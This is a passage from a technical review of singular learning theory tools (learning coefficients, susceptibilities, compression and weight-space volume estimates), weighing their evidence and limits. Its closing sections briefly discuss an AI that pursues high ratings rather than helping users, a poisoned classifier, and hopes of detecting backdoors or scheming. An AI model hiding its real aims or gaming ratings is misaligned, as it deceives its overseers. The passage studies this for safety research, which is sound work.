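Theorems guarantee that these estimators work in certain limits. Watanabe proved that the LLC estimator is right on average as the number of samples n goes to infinity, if β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that a version using the average loss over the whole data distribution converges to the exact coefficient as nβ grows. Both results assume exact draws from a bounded region around the trained weights. In practice, researchers draw samples approximately with SGLD and replace the bounded region with a Gaussian spring, which has no sharp boundary.

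The main results for susceptibilities come from *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026). The definition uses the population posterior, which depends on the loss averaged over the entire data distribution, but experiments can only use the empirical posterior, which depends on the loss on a finite dataset. Elliott and Murfet prove that the difference between the two versions of the susceptibility goes to zero in probability as nβ → ∞ and β → 0. Under a slightly stronger condition on the data, the average difference also goes to zero. The theorems allow singular models, but they require the loss to be an analytic function of the weights, the weights to lie in a bounded region, and the losses not to vary too much over the data.

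For the component loss, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The susceptibility itself goes to zero in the same limit, so even an estimator that always returned zero would have a vanishing error. In the earlier example with a training loss of w²/2 and a probe loss of 2w², the susceptibility is −1.5/(nβ)², which is −0.015 at nβ = 10 and −0.0000015 at nβ = 1,000. A more useful guarantee would show that the error becomes small relative to the susceptibility. The lemmas behind the theorem give some reason to expect this, since they show that the leading terms of the separate averages agree up to a relative error that shrinks like √β.

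The theorem does not establish how close the two versions are at nβ = 30. It also assumes exact draws, and Elliott and Murfet explicitly leave aside the error from SGLD.

In their primer, Elliott and Murfet offer a second justification that requires no limit. Take a fixed training set and multiply the loss on example i by a weight ρᵢ. The rate at which the posterior average of an observable φ changes with ρᵢ, starting from equal weights, is exactly

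−β · Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

where the covariance is over the empirical posterior and ℓᵢ is the loss on the example. The estimate therefore answers a precise question about the dataset at hand, even if that dataset is too small to represent the wider distribution. This argument still needs accurate draws.

No theorem currently guarantees that SGLD samples accurately in these models. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the standard proofs require the gradient of the loss to grow no faster than linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient can grow much faster. With the loss w⁴ and the settings from the table, one SGLD step without noise takes w = 6 to about −7.9, and the next takes it to about 22. A chain that starts at zero would almost never reach 6. This may be why short local runs work as well as they do, but their success is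 still unexplained.

### Bayesian posteriors and gradient descent

A Bayesian posterior does not, in general, describe the networks that gradient descent produces. If a network fits every training example perfectly, the gradient on each example is zero and gradient descent stops, but the posterior still spreads over all the nearby weights with low loss. Ordinary training also stops before it reaches an exact minimum, as Elliott and Murfet acknowledge in the primer. The mismatch is worse for restricted data because training never minimized the loss on that data alone.

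This matters less if a researcher only wants to describe the loss around a trained network. The posterior is then a way of choosing which nearby weights to examine, and it doesn't have to resemble training. The results depend on that choice, but they are still facts about the loss. To predict what a network will learn from different data, the researcher has to assume that gradient descent and the posterior respond similarly to the change in data.

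The evidence for that assumption is mixed. The retraining experiments on induction heads and parentheses mostly moved networks in the predicted direction, even though they started from random weights, far from the neighborhood that the localized posterior describes. But when Kreer and colleagues predicted the effects of changing a language model's fine-tuning data, Bayesian influence functions did worse than a method that uses only gradients. Researchers can use the theory to choose which changes to try, but they still have to retrain the network to find out what those changes do.

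### Agreement with other measurements

When averaged, Baker and colleagues' per-token susceptibilities closely match the ones they measured directly for whole datasets. The correlation is 0.958, and the slope is 9.79 where they expected 10. The two sets came from runs with different batch sizes and numbers of draws, so the agreement shows that the averages are reproducible.

Susceptibilities calculated from per-token values can still differ noticeably from direct measurements. On source code, the per-token values for head 0:0 imply a susceptibility of 0.016, and the direct measurement was between 0.01 and 0.02. For head 0:1, they imply −0.040, but the direct measurement was between −0.05 and −0.06. Each implied susceptibility is an average of positive and negative values that mostly cancel. For head 0:0, the positive values add up to about 171,600 and the negative ones to about −145,300,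 so an error of a few percent in either total would change the result substantially.

Values for single tokens are noisier. Baker and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws for these. Even if all 400 draws were independent, an estimated correlation between a head's loss and a token's loss would have a standard error of about 0.05. The actual error is larger because successive SGLD draws resemble each other. Averaging over tokens does not remove all of this noise, because every token uses the same draws.

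By contrast, susceptibilities had a negligible correlation with the effects of ablation. Baker and colleagues tested this for two heads, on source code and on mathematics problems, by comparing each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss when they replaced the head's output with zeros.

They interpret this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. In a passage from a court opinion, for instance, repeated sequences stood out in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in the effects of ablating it. The methods can be expected to differ because ablation is a large change that puts the network in an unusual state, and other heads may compensate for the missing one. A susceptibility depends on many smaller changes to the head's weights.

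The less favorable interpretation is that a susceptibility is a poor guide to what a head does for a particular token. If a head supports a prediction, removing the head should make that prediction worse. A more negative susceptibility always goes with a larger ablation effect in the one-weight quadratic model, but not in the real network. In that model, a token whose loss has curvature k has a susceptibility of −0.005(k − 1), and moving the weight by 1 raises its loss by k/2.

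A likely cause of the near-zero correlation with ablation is the response that all heads share. It accounts for nearly all the variance, so one head's raw susceptibilities mostly reflect this shared response, whereas ablation removes one head at a time. A fairer comparison would first subtract each token's average over the heads, then estimate how much sampling noise lowers the correlation. If the correlation remained near zero, calling a negative susceptibility "support" would be hard to defend. There is some reason to hope it would not remain there, because the second principal component, which appears once the shared response is set aside, separates the heads in line with their known roles.

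For whole components, estimated learning coefficients agree with ablation better than per-token susceptibilities do, at least on the synthetic brackets in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues also compared how each component's total curvature and the effect of ablation changed between neighboring training checkpoints. The typical correlation between these changes was 0.51 after adjustment for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

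Most of that agreement came from changes throughout the model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's curvature with the median ablation effect over all components, the correlation was still 0.50. With the ablation effect of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. They also tested a simpler and much more specific measure, which is how strongly the predictions respond to a slight rescaling of a component's output. Changes in this measure correlated with changes in the ablation effect at 0.97. Once they accounted for it, total curvature had almost no remaining association with ablation (0.07). The match is unsurprising because a slight rescaling is close to a partial ablation, but someone who only wants to know how important a component is can use this more direct measure instead of the learning coefficient.

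### Repetition and outside tests

Most findings about individual heads come from four networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Some, such as the link between the second principal component and the induction circuit, held in all four, while others, such as the multigram circuit and one induction head's specialization in code, are based only on the original network. Agreement across the four networks can show that a result isn't an accident of one starting point, but not that it holds for other architectures or data.

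One group, made up of Murfet, Hoogland and their collaborators at or around Timaeus, introduced restricted coefficients and susceptibilities and ran nearly all of the language-model experiments. Hoogland also co-authored the sampler benchmark. The group has published at major conferences, including the paper by Baker and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments.

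Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the most thorough outside test. Their results support a link between the loss landscape and the importance of components, but only in one model and mainly on synthetic text. They did not estimate susceptibilities, so their work does not test the response matrix or the clusters.

A smaller outside test examined the LLC of a whole toy network that learns to compress sparse features into two dimensions. In some training runs, the effective rank of the network's weight matrix stays near 1.8 and then jumps to 2. The LLC was higher at such a jump than at random points in the same run, but only about a quarter of 20 runs with different random seeds had a clean jump. The LLC also drifted about three times as much over training in a setting without such jumps as in the standard setting. A change in the LLC is therefore poor evidence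 on its own that a circuit has formed. The LLC may still be a valid measure of complexity, since a network's complexity can change without a circuit forming. The test did not cover restricted coefficients.

### Cost and larger models

Susceptibilities are expensive because each component needs its own draws. Baker and colleagues estimate that the time for one checkpoint is proportional to

m · C · (T + kF)

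where m is the number of components, C is the number of draws (on the order of 100), T is the time for a training step, k is the number of probe datasets and F is the time for a forward pass. For the small transformer, dataset-level susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints took about 200 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. Per-token susceptibilities at a single checkpoint took about 800 hours for the four networks together, or 200 per network. Training one of these networks takes about 6 hours.

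Following Pythia-1.4B through 20 checkpoints would cost about $100,000, at about $5,000 per checkpoint. Baker and colleagues say preliminary work suggests large savings, for instance from measuring only some of the heads. They see no theoretical or practical obstacle to scaling up to models with 10 billion weights.

The LLC estimates for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights treat the whole model as one component, so they need only one set of draws per checkpoint, while a full response matrix needs hundreds. These estimates show that SGLD can run at this scale, but not that it can measure hundreds of heads accurately enough to tell them apart.

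Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than compute. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in larger Pythia models and suspect that poorer sampling is partly responsible. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark reaches 100 million weights, but only for linear networks, which may not have all the kinds of degeneracy that transformers do. Baker and colleagues expect that analyzing larger models will take more than principal component analysis, and leave open whether more elaborate methods will find more complex structures.

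## Whether these measures can assign complexity to a behavior or a concept

Some arguments in AI alignment depend on which goals are simple. Suppose a model could do well in training by aiming either to help its users or to earn high ratings, and both aims lead to the same actions on all the training data. If training favors simple solutions, it should tend to produce the simpler aim. A data-restricted learning coefficient seems to offer a way to tell which aim is simpler. A researcher would estimate the coefficient on data where a model acts on one aim, then compare it with the coefficient of a model that has the other aim.

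This inference works only if the chosen data isolate the behavior, the coefficient describes the behavior and not just one network's way of producing it, and training tends to produce whatever has the lower coefficient.

### Whether data can isolate a behavior

Source code contains repeated variable names, brackets, indentation and common keywords, so a head's coefficient on code reflects all of them. A narrower dataset reduces this problem, but two different rules can still agree on every example in it.

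Suppose a model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ from two inputs, and in the chosen data both inputs always equal the correct answer. The loss on these data is then proportional to (a + b − 1)². A model with a = 1 and b = 0 copies the first input, and a model with a = 0 and b = 1 copies the second, so their predictions differ whenever the inputs differ. But the learning coefficient on the chosen data is 1/2 for both models, and the loss has exactly the same shape around both, so measuring the loss landscape on these data cannot distinguish them.

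In other models, the landscape does differ between solutions that give the same answers. The clearest evidence comes from Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of instructions. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) make the table continuous by letting the machine misread each entry with some probability. These probabilities act as the weights, and the loss is the average squared probability of a wrong answer. A machine that never misreads its table and answers every test input correctly has zero loss. They show that two such machines that compute the same function can have differently shaped landscapes around them.

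In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested whether susceptibilities can detect such differences. Their machines read a string from left to right and should accept it if it contains an A or a 0. The 28 test strings were all the strings of one to three symbols made from A and B alone or from 0 and 1 alone. Of about 30.5 billion possible tables, 18,980,499 classify all 28 strings correctly. Many of these differ only in entries that the machine never uses on the test strings. The researchers set the unused entries to a default, which left 38,019 machines. For each one, they estimated a response matrix with a row for every string and a column for every table entry that could vary.

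Each machine has two intermediate states besides its starting, accepting and rejecting states. In some machines, accepted and rejected strings never pass through the same intermediate state, so the outcome is settled once the machine leaves the starting state. Snikkers and colleagues call these machines path-separable. They prove that path separation limits two blocks of the response matrix to a rank of at most 2, where the rank is the number of independent patterns in a block. The estimated ranks of these blocks correctly identified which of the 38,019 machines were path-separable. The theorem does not guarantee that all the other machines exceed the limit, but in the experiments they did.

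They also prove that a machine's symmetries carry over to its response matrix. If exchanging A with 0 and B with 1 throughout the machine's table leaves the machine unchanged, the same exchange leaves the matrix unchanged. The estimates approximately agreed with this.

These results are the best evidence that the loss landscape contains information about how a system works, beyond the answers it gives. The researchers knew the exact structure of every machine, which nobody does for a language model. But the machines are tiny, and the researchers chose in advance which structures to look for.

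The study also leaves out machines that differ only in what they do outside the test strings, which is the case that matters most for goals. Each of the 38,019 machines stands for about 500 others on average, which take exactly the same steps on the test strings but can behave differently on longer strings or on mixed ones such as 0B1A. Setting the unused entries to a default removed these differences, so the experiment can't show whether the response matrix would reveal them. A network that aims to help users and one that aims to earn ratings might differ in how they compute their actions during training, as the 38,019 machines do, or they might differ only in parts that the training data never use.

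The Turing-machine work is part of a broader program that Hoogland (2025) described in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The program aims to relate training data to the structures that form inside a model, and to use this relationship to understand how the model generalizes. Hoogland compares the need for this understanding to the history of steam engines, where people needed a scientific understanding before they could prevent disasters. The program does not need a single number for the complexity of a goal, because it could identify the structure first and then work out what that structure would do in new situations.

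### Whether the coefficient belongs to the concept

Even with ideal data, a learning coefficient describes one set of weights in one architecture. The theory does not define a coefficient for honesty, or even for closing brackets, independently of a network that behaves that way. This is part of the objection in Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), which argues that it is a type error to call a function simple because its coefficient is low, since the same function can have a low coefficient in one architecture and a high one in another.

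A model with one weight w shows the problem. On the training inputs, its error is w(w − 1)², so its loss is w²(w − 1)⁴. On all other inputs, its output is

(1 − w) · S + w · R

where S is a simple rule and R is a table of random numbers. The model fits the training data perfectly at w = 0, where it follows the simple rule elsewhere, and at w = 1, where it gives random answers elsewhere. Near w = 0 the loss is about w², so the coefficient is 1/2. Near w = 1 it is about (w − 1)⁴, so the coefficient is 1/4. With enough data, a Bayesian learner therefore prefers the random answers. If we swap S and R, it prefers the simple rule. The theorems of singular learning theory hold in both cases, and they do not say which functions an architecture makes cheap.

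Skalse made the point with an example about polynomials. Commenters replied that the example was pathological, and that in practice the coefficient probably correlates well with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. One said the same criticism applies to Kolmogorov complexity. Another argued that if networks learn functions with low coefficients rather than ones with short programs, singular learning theory is the better theory of deep learning.

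Skalse agreed that the example was artificial and that low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural networks. The remaining disagreement was about what the theory explains, since Skalse holds that it cannot predict what networks learn without further assumptions about how they map weights to functions. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, commented that much of the dispute arises because the theory does not currently cover everything people want from it, such as an account of generalization from limited data. Forré added that the study of singular models need not focus on the learning coefficient alone.

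Skalse is right about the mathematics, and the concession about real networks is not enough to justify the inference about goals. Even if low coefficients correlated with short programs across many functions, we could not determine from that correlation which of two particular goals has the lower coefficient.

There is also a specific reason to expect the two kinds of simplicity to differ. In the model Murfet and Troiani use, the machine rereads a table entry each time it needs it, and each reading is wrong independently with probability e. If one wrong reading spoils the answer, the loss is about e², and the coefficient for this entry alone is 1/2. If the machine instead reads the entry three times and takes the majority, the answer is wrong only when at least two readings are wrong, which has probability about 3e². The loss is then about 9e⁴, and the coefficient is 1/4.

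The error-correcting machine needs a longer program, but its coefficient is lower in this direction. The extra instructions could raise it in other directions. Murfet and Troiani use the same effect to derive upper bounds on the coefficients of error-correcting machines. A goal that a network implements redundantly could therefore have a lower coefficient than a goal that is shorter to state. Arguments that training favors simple goals often rely on those goals being short to state.

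### Learning coefficients and compression

The coefficient does measure description length in one precise sense. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender who transmits n data points in two parts, first a description of a model and then the data encoded with the help of that model. They prove that, if some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly, there is a code whose total length exceeds the ideal length by

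λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here m is again the multiplicity. The code gives shorter descriptions to distributions that take up more volume in weight space. Sender and receiver must already share the architecture, so the description length is relative to that architecture, as we would expect from Skalse's objection.

For a trained network with d weights, Urdshals and colleagues argue less formally that the number of bits needed per weight, if the loss may rise by ε, is about

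(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

They tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At several points in training, they damaged the weights by different methods and measured how much damage it took to raise the loss by 0.5 nats (about 0.72 bits). They compared that amount with the estimated LLC.

| Method | What happened as the estimated LLC rose |
|---|---|
| Round every weight to an evenly spaced grid | The model needed a finer grid; the relationship was close to linear over much of training |
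| Replace weight matrices with products of smaller ones | The model mostly became harder to compress, but the trend went flat late in training for the largest model |
| Add noise in proportion to each weight | The model mostly tolerated less noise |
| Add equally strong noise to every weight | No simple trend, probably because the weights also change in size during training |
| Remove attention heads and retrain | The loss curves were too irregular to compare |

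For rounding, straight lines fit the chosen ranges of checkpoints with R² of at least 0.98. This is encouraging because there is no exact coefficient to check against at this scale, but R² exaggerates the strength of the evidence. In most of these models, the estimated LLC and the required number of grid values both rise during training, and plotting the grid values against the training step gives similar curves. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training could also fit well. Comparing models trained for equally long but in different ways would be a better test.

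The formula also fails badly if we take its numbers literally. The estimated coefficients are only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00000007 bits per weight. It also predicts that the number of bits rises linearly with λ, but the straight lines relate λ to the number of grid values, whose logarithm is the number of bits. Over a narrow range, both relationships can look linear.

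Rounding to a uniform grid is also poorly suited to detecting free directions. Suppose the loss is w₁², with no dependence on w₂, and ε = 0.0001. The learning coefficient is 1/2, so the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight. Keeping w₁ within 0.01 of its best value requires a grid spacing of at most 0.02, which takes about 5.6 bits for a range of length 1. A uniform grid uses the same 5.6 bits for w₂, although w₂ needs none.

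Rounding does measure steepness well. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ gives each weight an error with a variance of about Δ²/12, so a quadratic loss rises by about Δ²/24 times the sum of its curvatures. The LLC estimate is also a soft count of steep directions at the sampling settings used here, which Baker and colleagues chose for susceptibilities. The two measurements could therefore agree because both respond to curvature, even if neither is close to the exact coefficient.

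The experiments support the view that the estimates reflect how precisely a large network must store its weights. They do not show this for any single behavior, because they measure loss only as an average over ordinary pretraining text. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that a particular capability may need much less information than the whole model, since much of a model's capacity goes to memorized text. One could check this by compressing a model until it loses the capability, then comparing the result with a data-restricted coefficient. Their theory does not yet cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stages in which developers usually train a language model to act as an assistant.

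### What training favors

The remaining step is from a lower coefficient to a more likely outcome of training. In the free energy formula, n·Lₙ + λ log n, the coefficient competes with the loss. Suppose that n is one million and one solution has a coefficient that is lower by 2. Its advantage is

2 · log(1,000,000) ≈ 28 nats

If its loss is higher by 0.0001, its disadvantage is

1,000,000 · 0.0001 = 100 nats

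The more complex solution is favored by 72 nats. A difference of 0.0001 nats in average loss can come from a very rare mistake, such as one that adds 5 nats of loss on one example in 50,000. The coefficient determines which solution is favored only if the average losses differ by less than about 0.000028 nats.

The small transformer was trained on five million contexts of 1,024 tokens each. If each context counts as one sample, a difference of 2 in the coefficient corresponds to 31 nats, while a difference of 0.0001 in the loss per token corresponds to about 500,000 nats.

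If two aims lead to exactly the same predictions on all the training data, their losses are equal, and the learning coefficient can determine which is more probable. Murfet and Troiani describe this case for two Turing machines that both answer every input correctly. With a million samples, a coefficient lower by 2 would make one solution about 10¹² times as probable as the other, if nothing else differed.

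However, the formula uses the coefficient for the full training distribution, and a restricted coefficient can rank two solutions in the opposite order. Suppose a model has two solutions, P and Q. The table gives the loss around each on the data chosen to show a behavior and on the rest of the training data.

| Solution | Loss on chosen data | Loss on other data | λ on chosen data | λ on all data |
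|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | w₁² | w₂² + w₃² | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Q | w₁² + w₂² | w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 |

Q is simpler overall, even though P looks simpler on the chosen data, because Q produces the behavior with constraints that the other data impose anyway. With a million samples, Q is about 1,000 times as probable as P. Similarly, an aim that reuses what a network already needs for other tasks could add very little complexity, even if its restricted coefficient is high. Restricted coefficients do not generally add up to the full coefficient, so the researcher would have to estimate the full coefficient for each solution.

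The formula also leaves out terms that stay constant as n grows, and these can matter in a large network. If the loss is four times as steep along a direction, the low-loss region is half as wide along it. If one solution is four times as steep as another in 40 directions, its low-loss region is smaller by a factor of 2⁴⁰, a difference of about 28 nats. This would be enough to cancel a difference of 2 in the coefficient at a million samples, and a language model has millions or billions of directions.

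Murfet and Troiani expect such lower-order terms to matter when a learner chooses between programs, and call the coefficient only a starting point. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a stronger version of the argument, that with finite data the error in singular learning theory's (SLT's) approximation could be exponentially large in the number of weights. All of this concerns a Bayesian learner, which gradient descent resembles only imperfectly.

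### Estimating the volume itself

We can keep the constant terms by estimating the volume of a solution's region instead of the exponent at which the volume shrinks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) does this for the region of weights around a trained network that preserves its behavior. A nearby network preserves the behavior if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of its output probabilities from the original's stays below a limit, usually 0.01 nats. The paper weights the volume by the distribution of initial weights, so the result is the probability that a randomly initialized network falls in the region.

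For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. The estimate may be this low because the trained weights lie far from typical starting values, but the method also tends to underestimate the region's volume.

The method picks random directions from the trained weights and finds the distance r in each direction at which the behavior has changed by the allowed amount. For d weights, the plain volume is proportional to the average of r^d. With 31 million weights, a direction in which r is 0.1% longer contributes more than 10^13,000 times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a small random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose use the optimizer's stored gradient information to sample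 flat directions more often. This improves the estimate, but they don't know how close it is to the true volume.

This imprecision is a serious problem for comparing goals. At a million samples, a difference of 2 in the coefficient corresponds to 12 orders of magnitude in probability. The estimate for Pythia covers 360 million orders of magnitude, so an error of one part in 30 million would hide that difference. Errors that two similar networks share could cancel out, but this would need testing.

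The volume estimates also imply that far more directions matter than the LLC estimates do. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the allowed change in behavior, the volume scaled as that limit raised to a power of about d/2, where d is the number of weights, as in a regular model. For 31 million weights, the exponent is about 15 million, while the LLC estimates for Pythia models are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their choice of divergence or the weighting by starting values may explain the difference. The sampling method could also produce it. Almost every random direction has some component along a steep direction, so for a quadratic loss the distance r to the limit is proportional to the limit's square root. Because the volume is computed from r^d, its exponent is then d/2 even if many directions are free.

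Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and a "poisoned" version that was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on their training images, but the poisoned one generalized worse. At the end of training, its estimated volume was smaller, which suggests a more complex solution. The difference appeared even when they measured the volume on clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

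This is some evidence that a measurement on one set of data can reveal a difference in behavior on other data, but the measurement does not identify the behavior. The sign of the difference in volume also depends on the training step. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and this reversed only at around step 30,000, when it began to overfit. The volume also covers only the region around one network. Other networks with the same behavior can lie far away in weight space, and the total probability of the behavior would have to include them all.

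Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems, to learn how hard they are for a model. They also hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, but they did not test either idea. A direct test would start with networks trained to have different aims but act alike on the training data. Researchers would estimate each network's coefficient or volume on the full training distribution, predict which aim is more likely to emerge, and then train new networks from scratch to check the prediction. The experiment on two rules for parentheses came closest to this design, but its rules were simple and the researchers could check directly which one a network had learned.
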